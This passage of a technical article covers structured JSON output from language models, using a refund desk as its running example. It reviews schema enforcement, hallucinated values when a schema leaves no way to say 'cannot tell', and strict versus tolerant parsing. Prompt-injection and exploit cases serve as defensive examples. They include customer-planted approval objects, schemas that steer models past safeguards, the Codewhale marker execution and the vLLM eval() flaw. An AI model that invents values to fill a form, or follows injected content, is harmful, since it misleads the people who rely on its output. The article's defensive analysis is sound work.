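The totals are similar, but GPT-5.6 needed the second attempt three times and Claude needed it 1,704 times. An earlier version of the analysis therefore reported that Claude's server rejected 62% of the schemas. Most of those failures occurred because the researchers exceeded a limit of 20 new grammars per minute. Only 245 were true rejections, or 18.8% of the 1,301 requests in which the server either accepted or rejected the schema. Size and compilation limits caused 132 of these rejections, and an unsupported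 form of `additionalProperties` caused 89.

Failures rose with schema complexity. Claude's server rejected 4.5% of the simplest schemas and 91% of the most complex. OpenAI's server accepted nearly all the schemas, but GPT-5.6's compliance fell from 99.6% on the simplest to 84.4% on the most complex, of which there were only 32. The researchers had left strict enforcement off for both models. The limit on new grammars suggests that Claude's server compiled the schemas anyway. GPT-5.6's failures look like those of a model working without a mask.

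When Claude's server accepted a schema, 99.9% of the 1,056 replies matched it, so only about one failed. This is strong evidence that masking works once a service accepts the schema. A program that falls back to plain JSON mode, as the researchers' script did, loses that protection, mainly on the complex schemas where it is most needed.

None of these figures measures whether the values are right. In a separate check of 100 replies from GPT-5-nano, all of which matched their schemas, the researchers changed 31.7% of the values after reading the source pages.

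### Whether the program still needs to check

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), promised a simpler codebase that "no longer needs failover logic or complex error handling". OpenAI's guide likewise lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" among the benefits.

Constrained decoding would have prevented every code fence in Verma's study. With it, a developer can delete the warnings in capital letters and most of the retries. But nearly half of the fenced replies were also too long, and both models that wrote them came from Anthropic, whose server does not enforce length. If the developer had also removed the validator, every overlong reply would have been accepted.

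The companies' instructions include conditions and checks that their slogans omit. OpenAI stated in 2024 that a reply will match the schema if the model has not refused and nothing has cut the reply short, so the program must check both conditions. Google's *Structured outputs* states that replies will follow the schema, but its sample code still passes each finished reply through a validator.

A validator for the refund object takes a few lines of code and runs in far less time than the model needs to generate one token. It catches the 900,000 cents, the capital letter, the setting that an intermediary dropped and the fallback to plain JSON mode, even if the developer didn't know they could happen.

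## Writing a schema that leaves room for a true answer

Suppose a customer sends the refund desk a message that says only "see attached", and the attachment failed to upload. The schema requires a decision and an amount, but the message supports neither. If only the prompt asks for JSON, the model might write that it cannot see what went wrong. The parser rejects that sentence, and someone finds it in the log. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing the sentence at all, so the model has to fill in the form:

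```json
{"decision": "deny", "amount_cents": 0, "reason": "No evidence of damage."}
```

This reply is valid, but the customer loses the refund. Lijin, in *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence*, warns that enforcement can replace obvious parsing errors with subtle quality errors. Lijin's company, Boundary, makes a rival tool that parses free-form replies, but the warning doesn't depend on that tool. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this result in small models "wrong answer, valid schema".

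Such errors can be common even without enforcement. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, fine-tuned two small models to turn pizza orders into structured data. When Qwen3.5-0.8B wrote JSON, 14.9% of its replies were readable but wrong, and only 0.3% were unreadable. Enforcing the format could have helped only with the 0.3%. When the model used a format made of ordinary words, such as "pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni", readable errors fell to 4.5% and unreadable replies rose to 4.6%, but it got more orders right overall.

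### When the input holds no answer

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models questions that their input could not answer. The main test used 40 social media posts that showed how many likes and replies each had received, but not what the replies said. The models had to describe people's reactions in three formats: in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null in every field, and in JSON that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. Any definite answer was an invention. The table shows how often each model invented one:

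| Model | Prose | JSON with a "cannot answer" value | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the schema itself causes models to invent reactions. The strongest evidence is GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in one of 40 prose replies but did so every time the schema left no alternative. Most of the open models invented reactions in prose too, so the schema could not increase their rate by much.

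Haiku and Opus stayed honest under the impossible schema mainly by breaking it. Haiku answered in prose all 40 times and Opus 39 out of 53 times. They could do this because the JSON instruction was only in the prompt and no software enforced it. A mask would prevent prose replies, but Usman did not test the Claude models with one.

Adding a "cannot answer" value solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but barely helped Sonnet. Haiku did worse with it, inventing reactions in 58% of replies, probably because the schema no longer looked impossible. According to the paper's abstract, all nine open models ignored the value, but Gemma 4 26B avoided inventing anything in 40% of replies.

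Usman then enforced the schema on five open models. They invented reactions in 98% to 100% of replies when the schema had no "cannot answer" value, and in all 200 replies when it had one. Although the mask allowed the value, none of those 200 replies used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Twelve used it for a less important field, how controversial the post was.

An instruction in the prompt did not reliably replace a way out in the schema. Usman ran six models ten times each, telling them not to infer sentiment but giving them the schema without a way out. The instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5. It did stop Phi-4, which returned null in every field.

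A second test, closer to the refund desk, used 20 support tickets that listed details such as priority and earlier contacts but included no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 made up a value for the required sentiment field all 20 times, for example reporting a "frustrated" customer, because the field's fixed list left no room for a disclaimer. It never made up a quote, because the quote field accepted text and it could write "no quote available" there. At the refund desk, the model might put its disclaimer in "reason", which the program never reads, and still give a definite decision, which the program acts on.

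None of the three Claude models invented anything about these customers, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the social media posts. A model's result on one kind of form is therefore a poor guide to its result on another. The inputs were also artificial and covered only these two settings, so the rates show that models can invent answers but don't measure how often they do so in real use.

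### A revised refund schema

The refund desk's original schema has "review" for difficult claims, but no value for a missing amount. This version adds one, among other changes:

```json
{"type": "object", "additionalProperties": false,
 "required": ["reason", "decision", "amount_cents"],
 "properties": {
   "reason": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 500},
   "decision": {"enum": ["approve", "deny", "review", "cannot_tell"]},
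   "amount_cents": {"type": ["integer", "null"], "minimum": 0}}}
```

"cannot_tell" means the message lacks the information needed for a decision, while "review" means the information is there but a person should judge it. The program might ask the customer a question in the first case and send the message to a member of staff in the second. When there is no amount to pay, the model can write null instead of zero, which could also mean that the customer is owed nothing. The schema still permits an approval with a null amount, so the program has to check for that combination.

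A closed list suits the decision because the program needs a branch for every value it might receive. It can also make answers more accurate. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 17.4% from limiting answers to a form that the correct one had to take, such as exactly four letters in a puzzle about four names. But the list has to be complete. Without "cannot_tell", the mask would force the model to pick one of the other three decisions even when it couldn't tell which was right.

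Numeric limits carry a similar risk. Suppose a customer asks for $80 and the model wrongly starts to approve it by writing 8000, the amount in cents. An engine that enforces a maximum of 5000 allows "800" and then blocks the last zero, so the desk pays $8. The revised schema therefore doesn't enforce the maximum during generation. The model can finish writing 8000, and the validator then rejects it, so someone can see the error.

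The length limit on "reason" is now 500 characters instead of 200. Models often overshoot such limits slightly, and a mask that enforces the limit cuts the text off. A limit is still useful because it stops a long reason from using up the reply's tokens before the model writes the decision.

Forbidding undeclared fields prevents a model from adding a field such as `"note": "only if the photo shows damage"` to an approval. A program that doesn't read that field would pay without checking the condition.

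Keeping the schema small also helps. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the schema settings of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on data extraction and found that accuracy could fall even when the JSON was valid. With a 369-field schema for company filings, no reply was valid.

A model can wrongly return "cannot_tell" when the input contains the answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained their models to refuse anything that was not purely an order. On average, the models refused at least 95.9% of unsuitable inputs in every format, but they also refused 2.1% to 10.1% of real orders. With the word format, Qwen refused 6.1% of orders that included a greeting, "please" or "thanks", and 2.6% of other orders, because the training orders contained none of these phrases.

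Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refund messages are unanswerable and the model correctly marks them all "cannot_tell". If it also marks 3% of the other 980, or about 29 messages, most of its "cannot_tell" replies would be unnecessary. A test set for this value therefore needs both answerable and unanswerable messages, including polite ones.

### The reason before the decision

The revised schema also moves "reason" to the front, because a reason written after the decision can justify the decision but cannot change it.

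Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, measured how a reasoning field placed before the answer affects accuracy. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names, using definitions in the schema. Adding the field raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 77% to 98%, GPT-5.4's from 80% to 100% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 54% to 78%. Lin did not test the same field after the answer, but in that position it could not have affected the category.

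Models that reason before replying may need the field less. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 100% without it. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still rose from 82% to 99% when the field was added.

Listing "reason" first in a schema does not always make the model write it first. JSON objects have no fixed order, so a validator accepts the fields in any sequence. A developer should check some raw replies to see whether the engine keeps the order.

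### Whether a format makes answers worse

Field order is also part of a dispute over whether formats lower the quality of answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared prose with JSON and other formats on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. The formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks. When asked to join the last letters of several names, Llama scored 70.1% in prose and 28.0% in JSON. Only 0.15% of its JSON replies failed to parse, so parsing failures cannot explain this drop. They probably explain much of Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 86.5% to 23.4% on school maths, where about 60% of replies failed to parse.

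OpenAI's JSON mode did especially badly on the last-letter task, where Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had put the answer before the reason in every reply. Structured formats often helped with classification, where the model only had to choose from a list. On one set of medical diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in prose and 84.9% in JSON mode.

In November 2024, the makers of the Outlines engine published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, which objected that the prompts for prose and JSON were different. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored one to four points higher with enforcement than without it on three of the reasoning tasks. Kurt's company has an interest in this result, and four points on the 150 last-letter questions is only six answers. But Lijin, who competes with that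 company, calls the criticism of Tam's method "entirely valid" while still believing that formats can harm reasoning.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 have not settled the question. In December 2025, Lijin reported that GPT-5.2 read 0.46 bananas on a receipt as 1 under OpenAI's schema setting but got the quantity right in a free-form reply. The free-form prompt also told the model to explain its reasoning first, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the schema.

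*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately. Six open models averaged 61.5% in prose, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Three of the four commercial models lost nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found the opposite on 200 school maths problems. Asking for JSON changed scores little, but enforcing it lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 and Llama 3.1 8B by 25.3.

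Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, attributes the loss to how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both prose and JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in prose to 52.5% in JSON, and GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that hit the token limit, but GPT-4o mini's loss remained when Fan raised the limit. On easier problems, JSON changed each of the four tested models' scores by at most four points.

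The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| Test | Models | What changed between conditions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | Five from 2024 or earlier | Format and prompt | Lower on reasoning, often higher on classification |
| Kurt | Llama 3 8B | Enforcement | 1 to 4 points higher |
| Lee and colleagues | Six open, four commercial | Request, then enforcement | Lower on open models, mostly from the request |
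| Verma | Three open | Request, then enforcement | Lower, mostly from enforcement |
| Fan | Four commercial | Prose or a long JSON form | Lower on hard tasks for three of the four |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten open | Enforcement | Equal or higher |

The number of fields in a schema matters. Fan's schema included separate fields for the known values, the approach and each checked step, while Lee and colleagues' schema had only reasoning and answer fields. This may be why Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's test and none in theirs.

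The experiments also differed in how much they let models reason. A model that is only asked for JSON can work through a problem in prose before writing the object, but a mask that starts at the first token prevents this. That could explain some of the loss Verma measured. The scoring rules differed too. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted replies, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted any answer they could not extract as wrong, a rule that favours enforcement.

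Nguyen and colleagues also prove that enforcing the schema cannot make the correct reply less likely if the schema allows that reply and the reasoning before it stays the same. Masking divides a valid reply's probability by Z values that are never greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall.

Despite this guarantee, masking can replace errors that a validator would catch with errors that it would miss. In the earlier example with "refund", "review", "approve" and "appeal", suppose that "approve" is correct. Masking raises its probability from 49.5% to 50%, consistent with the proof. But half the replies would have been invalid without the mask, and with it half are "review", which is valid but wrong.

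When a format lowers accuracy, letting the model answer in prose and then convert the answer to JSON usually recovers most of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' tests, using a second call for the conversion significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens.

A refund decision is more like classification than competition maths, so a short schema with the reason first will probably reduce accuracy only slightly. The desk can check this by running the same labelled messages with enforcement on and off, keeping the prompt the same and counting unreadable replies as failures.

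### Descriptions and who may write them

Each field in a schema can have a description, such as "the refund in cents". A validator ignores this text, but a model may treat it as an instruction. Lin tested how much weight models give these descriptions by moving category definitions between the system prompt and the schema. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 11 to 13 points higher with the definitions in the system prompt. For the other models, the placement made little difference.

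Lin then put the correct definitions in the prompt and swapped them around in the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests it was following the schema's wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to about 75%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 18 to 20 points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 5 to 7, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. This was one small task with completely contradictory definitions, so a slightly outdated description might do less harm.

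One wrong word in a field's description can cause a wrong payment. If an outdated description of "amount_cents" says "in dollars", the model might write 12 for a $12 refund, and the customer would receive 12 cents. It is safest to keep each definition in one place in the code and generate both the prompt and the schema from it.

A model can follow the schema when it conflicts with the prompt, so only someone the shop trusts to write the prompt should write the schema. This applies to the field names, permitted values and descriptions, since the model may read all of them. Security researchers have also found that a schema supplied by an attacker can steer models past their safeguards.

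The refund program should therefore load its schema from the shop's own code, never from a customer's message or a web page. If partners need different forms, the shop can write and review several schemas and let each partner choose one by name. The shop should treat permitted values that come from outside, such as product names entered by sellers, with the same caution as a customer's message.

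## Parsing the reply strictly

The refund desk's schema is useful only if the program checks the whole reply against it before acting on any part. STORM's code checks only the beginning of a reply. A program that receives a reply in pieces can also easily act too early, because a complete `"decision": "approve"` may arrive several seconds before the rest of the object, and the rest may never arrive.

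### Full recognition before use

Security researchers worked out a rule for accepting input long before programs used language models. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) proposed treating the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, which is a set of strings that a grammar defines exactly. A piece of code called a recogniser checks whether the whole input belongs to that set, and the rest of the program runs only if it does. This approach became known as language-theoretic security, or LangSec, and one of its slogans is "Full Recognition Before Processing!"

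A LangSec handout describes a design in which the recogniser either rejects an input or converts it into structured data, and the rest of the program never touches the original text. At the refund desk, the parser and the validator together form the recogniser. The payment code receives a decision, an amount and a reason, but not the string they came from.

In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues call the opposite habit "shotgun parsing", in which a programmer scatters checks through the code that processes the input. When a late check fails, the program has already acted on the earlier part of the input. Suppose the refund program reads the decision and emails the customer that the refund is approved before it finds that the amount is missing. Rejecting the reply at that point doesn't undo the email.

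Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimate that avoiding seven common input-handling mistakes in the design would have prevented 35 of them. They attribute 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to code that processed invalid input instead of rejecting it. They made these judgements in hindsight and advocate the method themselves, and OpenSSL reads far more complicated formats than a refund object. Still, the review shows how much damage careless parsing can do even in software written with security in mind.

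### The robustness principle

An older rule, the robustness principle, seems to recommend the opposite of strict parsing. Under this rule, programmers should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Specifications for the internet's basic protocols, written in 1980, included this rule, which is also called Postel's principle after the engineer Jon Postel. A refund program that removes code fences, fixes stray commas and searches prose for an object is liberal in what it accepts.

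Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, argue that programmers have read too much into the principle. Under one of the 1980 specifications, programmers should overlook only "technical errors where the meaning is still clear". A message's clarity depends on which other messages it could be confused with, so nobody can judge it from that message alone. Their replacement rule begins "Be definite about what you accept."

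If the model at the refund desk writes `"amount_cents": 12.50`, the program should reject the value rather than change it to 1250, even though a person would assume that the model meant dollars. The same mistake on a $12 refund produces `12`, which the program would accept as 12 cents. It would then correct some customers' refunds and pay others a hundredth of what they were due. If the program rejects 12.50, the developer at least learns that the model is confusing the units.

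Thomson and Schinazi (2023) keep part of the principle in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document. They agree that software should survive other programs' bugs and deliberate attacks, but they no longer consider it good practice in every situation to accept input that the specification did not foresee. If receivers quietly accept a faulty message, the sender's developers never hear about the fault. Other software then has to accept it too, and the fault becomes part of the standard in practice. Thomson and Schinazi recommend reporting such errors as fatal so that someone fixes the cause.

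The refund desk has a smaller version of this problem. A parser that silently removes code fences hides that the prompt is not working. The developer may find out only when another program, with a stricter parser, starts reading the same replies.

The board broadly approved Thomson and Schinazi's advice, but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that it applies everywhere. The advice also assumes that people can update the software at fault. A shop can change its prompt, schema and parser, but it usually can't repair the model. This is the best argument for some tolerance at the refund desk.

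A program can be tolerant without guessing. Thomson and Schinazi accept formats that explicitly allow several ways of writing the same thing, provided the specification defines each one precisely. Momot and colleagues likewise advise developers who must support a faulty sender to add its input to the specification, which lets reviewers see exactly what the program accepts.

### Reading a refund reply step by step

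A strict reader for the refund desk takes about twenty lines of Python. `validate` stands for a call to a JSON Schema library:

```python
import json

def unique_fields(pairs):
    names = [name for name, value in pairs]
    if len(names) != len(set(names)):
        raise ValueError("duplicate field")
    return dict(pairs)

def no_constants(text):
    raise ValueError("not a JSON number: " + text)

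def read_reply(raw, ended_normally):
    if not ended_normally:
        raise ValueError("refused or cut off")
    if len(raw) > 8192:
        raise ValueError("too large")
    value = json.loads(raw.decode("utf-8"),
                       object_pairs_hook=unique_fields,
                       parse_constant=no_constants)
    validate(value, REFUND_SCHEMA)
    return value
```

The program sets `ended_normally` from the API's stop reason and checks it before parsing. A strict parser would reject a truncated refund object anyway, but it can accept a truncated reply in a simpler format. For example, a bare number is valid JSON, so if the length limit cuts 1250 off after two digits, the remaining 12 parses without an error.

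**Size and nesting.** The longest allowed reason has 500 characters. JSON's escape codes can take up to 12 bytes per character, so a valid reason could fill 6,000 bytes, and a limit of 8,192 bytes leaves room for the rest of the reply. Bray's JSON standard lets parsers limit both the size of a text and the depth of its nesting. Many parsers call themselves again at each opening bracket, so a reply made of thousands of brackets can exhaust the memory reserved for such calls. On such a reply, Python can raise a `RecursionError`, which is not a kind of `ValueError`, so the calling code must catch both.

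**Decoding.** Python's `decode("utf-8")` raises an error if the bytes are not valid UTF-8. A programmer can tell it to skip invalid bytes instead, but then "app" and "rove" with an invalid byte between them would become "approve". Hosted services usually deliver text already decoded, so this step matters most to developers who run their own models.

JSON's escape codes can cause similar trouble later. The grammar allows `"\uDEAD"`, which is half of a two-part code and represents no character on its own. Bray warns that programs may report different lengths for such a string, or crash. The desk can catch it by encoding the reason as UTF-8 before accepting the reply, since Python raises an error when it meets an unpaired half.

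A program should parse the whole reply as a single JSON value. `json.loads` enforces this by allowing only whitespace before and after the value. Python's `raw_decode` reads one value and returns it with the position where it stopped. If the model writes a denial, then changes course and adds an approval in a second object, `json.loads` rejects the reply, but `raw_decode` returns the denial, and the program has to check for the remaining text itself.

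**Numbers.** JSON has no way to write infinity or NaN, the "not a number" value that some calculations produce. But Bray's standard lets parsers accept extensions, and Python's parser accepts `NaN` by default. NaN is never greater or less than another number, so a hand-written check that rejects amounts greater than 5000 would let it through if `no_constants` didn't stop it earlier.

A program can misread a very large number even when the number is valid JSON. Python turns `1e400` into infinity, which the schema's integer rule should then reject. Many programs can change the last digits of whole numbers above 9,007,199,254,740,991. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015), which defines a stricter profile of JSON, recommends sending such numbers as strings. A shop with 17-digit order numbers should send them as strings too.

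**Fields and limits.** The validator then applies the full schema, including the $50 maximum that the desk left out during generation. It also rejects undeclared fields, because one might contain a condition on the approval. The I-JSON standard suggests that protocols require receivers to ignore fields they don't recognise, which is useful when separate organisations add features at different times. The refund desk doesn't need this, because its prompt and parser belong to the same shop and can change together.

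The function returns the validated value, and only that value should go to the payment code. If the program forwards the original text, the payment code has to parse it again and may get a different result. Momot and colleagues describe the Android "Master Key" bugs, in which the code that checked an app's signature and the code that installed the app parsed the same package differently. An attacker could get one set of contents verified and another installed. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs.

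### One object, two decisions

JSON has an ambiguity that could cause the same problem at the refund desk. This object, shortened to the field that matters, follows the grammar:

```json
{"decision": "deny", "decision": "approve"}
```

A model might repeat a field without any attack, because it can't delete a denial it has already written and repeating the field is one way to correct itself. A customer could also ask for both values. An engine that fixes the fields and their order would prevent the repetition, but specifying the format only in the prompt would not.

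Bray's standard says that names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which in internet standards is a strong recommendation, not a requirement. It warns that software handles duplicate names unpredictably. Many parsers keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return every pair. *JSON Lesson* (2013) points out that the JavaScript standard requires later values to overwrite earlier ones.

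Suppose the shop's audit program keeps the first value and its payment service keeps the last. The audit log then records a denial, but the payment service sends the money. Both programs parsed the text in a way the standard describes or at least doesn't forbid.

A schema cannot catch this, because validation runs only after parsing. If the parser has dropped "deny", the validator receives an ordinary approval. In a 2013 message to an IETF mailing list, Bray complained that most libraries handle duplicate names silently and cannot report them to the program. In the Python reader, `unique_fields` avoids this problem by checking the list of pairs before Python turns it into a dictionary.

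I-JSON forbids duplicate names outright, and it compares names after converting any escape codes. That detail matters for this object:

```json
{"decision": "deny", "\u0064ecision": "approve"}
```

`\u0064` is another way to write the letter "d", so both fields have the same name. Searching the raw text for a second `"decision"` would miss the repetition, but `unique_fields` finds it because the parser has already converted the escape.

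Ordinary JSON still allows duplicate names. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) lists a complaint that the recommendation to use unique names contradicts a parallel JSON standard, which doesn't require them. A reviewer rejected the complaint. The security firm Bishop Fox describes programmers who deliberately write a field twice, first with a comment and then with the real value, relying on the parser to discard the comment. Refund replies don't need such comments, so the desk loses nothing by rejecting duplicate names.

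### What tolerant parsing recovers

A strict parser rejected more than half of the replies in the fact-checking test described earlier, although a tolerant one could read nearly all of them. Discarding the rejected replies would have meant paying for more calls or losing the results.

Tolerant parsing is also common. Weng and colleagues studied 40 systems and found code that extracts or cleans up the usable part of a reply in 36 of them. They found checks against a schema or type in 32, and checks against a list or range of allowed values in 24.

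*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) describes a typical tolerant parser. GPT-4o mini graded other models' replies and had to return JSON with a label such as "harmful" or "gibberish". The parser removed any code fence, took the first stretch of text in curly brackets, parsed it, and renamed fields such as "classification" to "label". If that failed, it searched the reply for one of the permitted labels. After these steps, none of the 72,620 grades was unreadable.

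That zero counts only the replies that every step failed to parse, so it excludes any that the software misread. Searching for labels is especially risky here, because "mixed_gibberish_harmful" contains two of the other labels, and a sentence such as "this is not harmful" contains one. Broadwater did check 100 randomly chosen grades by hand. A rare misreading would also do little harm in this study, since each grade only contributes to an average, but at a refund desk each misreading could trigger a mistaken payment.

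Searching for an object can also turn another person's words into the answer. Suppose a customer who has guessed the format includes an approval in the complaint, and the model declines to copy it:

```
I can't return {"reason": "Agreed by phone.", "decision": "approve", "amount_cents": 5000} as the message asks. It gives no evidence of damage.
```

A program that takes the first object in the reply finds a valid approval and pays $50, although the model refused. Validation doesn't catch this, because the customer wrote the object to fit the schema. Taking the last object or requiring exactly one gives the same result, since the reply contains only one.

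Programmers often look for the object with a regular expression, a compact pattern for searching text, but simple patterns can select the wrong text. A pattern that stops at the first closing brace cuts the object short if the reason mentions a box marked "{fragile}". A pattern that runs to the last closing brace avoids this, but if the reply contains two objects, it selects both and everything between them. Sassaman and colleagues give matching nested structures with regular expressions as a familiar example of a recogniser too weak for its input.

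JSON repair tools go further and change the text until it parses. Removing a comma after the last field is harmless, but repairing `"amount_cents": 1,250` is risky because the tool could delete the comma and get 1250, or discard the "250" and get 1. Adding a missing quotation mark and brace to a truncated reply hides that the model had not finished. Momot and colleagues advise against supplying missing end marks, and note that attackers like to use a program's corrections to activate a malicious input.

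Code fences are a better candidate for tolerance because no JSON text begins with a backtick, so a fenced reply cannot be confused with a valid plain one. The desk can specify that if the first line of the reply is three backticks, with or without the word "json", and the last line is three backticks, the program removes those two lines. The rest must still go through the strict reader, because more than half of the fenced replies in Verma's study broke another rule.

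The methods treat the same replies differently:

| Reply | Strict reader | One outer fence removed, then strict reader | Search for the first object, then validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain valid object | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A valid object inside one fence | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Sure, here is the JSON:" and a valid object | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| A refusal that quotes the customer's approval | Rejects | Rejects | Pays the customer |
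| An object with two decisions | Rejects | Rejects | Depends on the parser |

By parsing strictly, the desk loses replies like the one in the third row, which opens with a harmless "Sure, here is the JSON:". But software that skips this opening to find the JSON will also skip a refusal. Such openings were rare in Verma's study, so a desk with similar replies would lose few this way.

A workable rule is for the program to make only changes chosen in advance, log each one, and validate the complete result. No change may guess at a field that triggers an action. Changing "Approve" to "approve" can meet this rule, because it is still clear which permitted value the model wrote. Changing "refund" to "approve" does not, and neither does renaming "amount" to "amount_cents", because the model may have given the amount in dollars. The log shows whether a change has become so common that the prompt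 needs fixing.

A library may correct the model's reply before the developer's code runs. Weng and colleagues recommend that parsers in shared frameworks raise an error on failure and never fall back to treating the reply as free text. The developer can then choose how the program handles the error, which isn't possible if the library never reports it.

### When the parser is the weak point

Weng and colleagues found one of the clearest failures in Codewhale, an open-source coding agent. Codewhale runs part of a reply as Python if the reply contains a code fence labelled "repl". It does not ask the user first, and although its documentation calls the feature "sandboxed", the code does not run in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what code can do). Codewhale looks for this marker anywhere in the text, so it does not distinguish code meant to be run from a sentence about the marker.

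The researchers tried ten times to make a real model trigger this. The attacker's code never ran, but in one attempt the model mentioned the marker while refusing, and Codewhale ran two fragments of its explanation as Python. In six of the other nine attempts, no check would have stopped Codewhale from running code in the reply, but the reply lacked the closing fence that the parser needs.

A parser can also read the wrong part of a reply and miss the answer. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced*, studied content guards, which are models that label a prompt safe or unsafe before another model answers it. Their code compared the probabilities of the two labels at the position where the verdict should appear. One guard writes two line breaks before its verdict, so the code read a position where neither label was likely. It reported that the guard blocked nothing, although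 the guard blocks almost everything.

Zhang and colleagues now add up the probabilities of the two labels at the position they read. If the average total is not close to one, they treat the result as a format failure rather than a finding about the guard. The error affected only a measurement, but a live service that read the verdict the same way would have let every harmful prompt through without reporting a problem.

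The most serious case involved vLLM, open-source software for running language models on a server. GitHub's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (August 2025) disclosed that vLLM's parser for tool calls from the Qwen3-Coder model passed arguments of unknown type to Python's `eval()` function, which runs a string as code. If the operator had turned on tool calling and selected that parser, a logged-in user could run code on the server by getting the model to put it in such an argument.

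PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), in the Python advisory database, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates it "Important" rather than critical because an attacker needs login credentials, and confirms that the developers have fixed it. The login requirement may protect less than it seems to, since a legitimate user's request could include a web page with an injected instruction. Bray's standard warned in 2017 that parsing JSON with `eval()` is generally an unacceptable security risk, because the text may contain code as well as data.

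GitLab (2025) lists a flaw in another vLLM parser, published in May 2025, that an attacker could exploit without running any code. The parser detected tool calls with a complicated, nested regular expression. With some patterns of this type, the software tries an enormous number of ways to match certain texts, so a short input can take a very long time to process. An attacker could use this to slow the server severely or make it unavailable. A size limit alone may not prevent this, which is another reason to use an ordinary JSON parser and a time limit instead of a complicated regular expression.

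## Checking a valid reply before acting on it

Suppose a customer paid $30.00 for a kettle that arrived broken and mentions that another shop sells the same kettle for $42.00. The model returns this reply:

```json
{"reason": "Kettle arrived broken; a new one costs $42.00.", "decision": "approve", "amount_cents": 4200}
```

The strict reader accepts the reply because 4,200 is a whole number below the limit of 5,000. The shop would then refund $12 more than it received. Only the order record shows the mistake, so the program needs another check between the reader and the payment.

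A reply can also be accurate but unauthorised. If the customer quotes a neighbour's order number, the amount may match that order exactly, but this customer has no right to the money.

### How often valid replies contain wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models in April 2026 on questions whose answers were in the supplied text. Each question had a schema and a correct answer that people had written and a model had cross-checked. The main score, value accuracy, is the share of values in the correct answer that the reply matches exactly. A reply that breaks the schema scores zero.

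The material came from Wikipedia, PDF documents and recorded meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as transcripts, so the test did not measure how well they see or hear. The table shows the model with the best value accuracy on each source:

| Source | Questions | Best model | Replies that fit the schema | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
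| Images (PDF documents) | 209 | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Audio (meetings) | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

Excluding the invalid replies would raise the last figure only to about 28%. On text, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's replies followed the schema, but only 48.6% were correct in every field. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35". That value has the right type and looks plausible, so finding the error requires checking the transcript.

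Enforcing the schema made little difference to the accuracy of the values. When Singh and colleagues turned on the companies' schema settings for three models, accuracy on the meetings changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4's share of valid replies fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. A working mask should prevent invalid replies except when a reply is cut off, so some replies may have hit the test's limit of 2,048 tokens.

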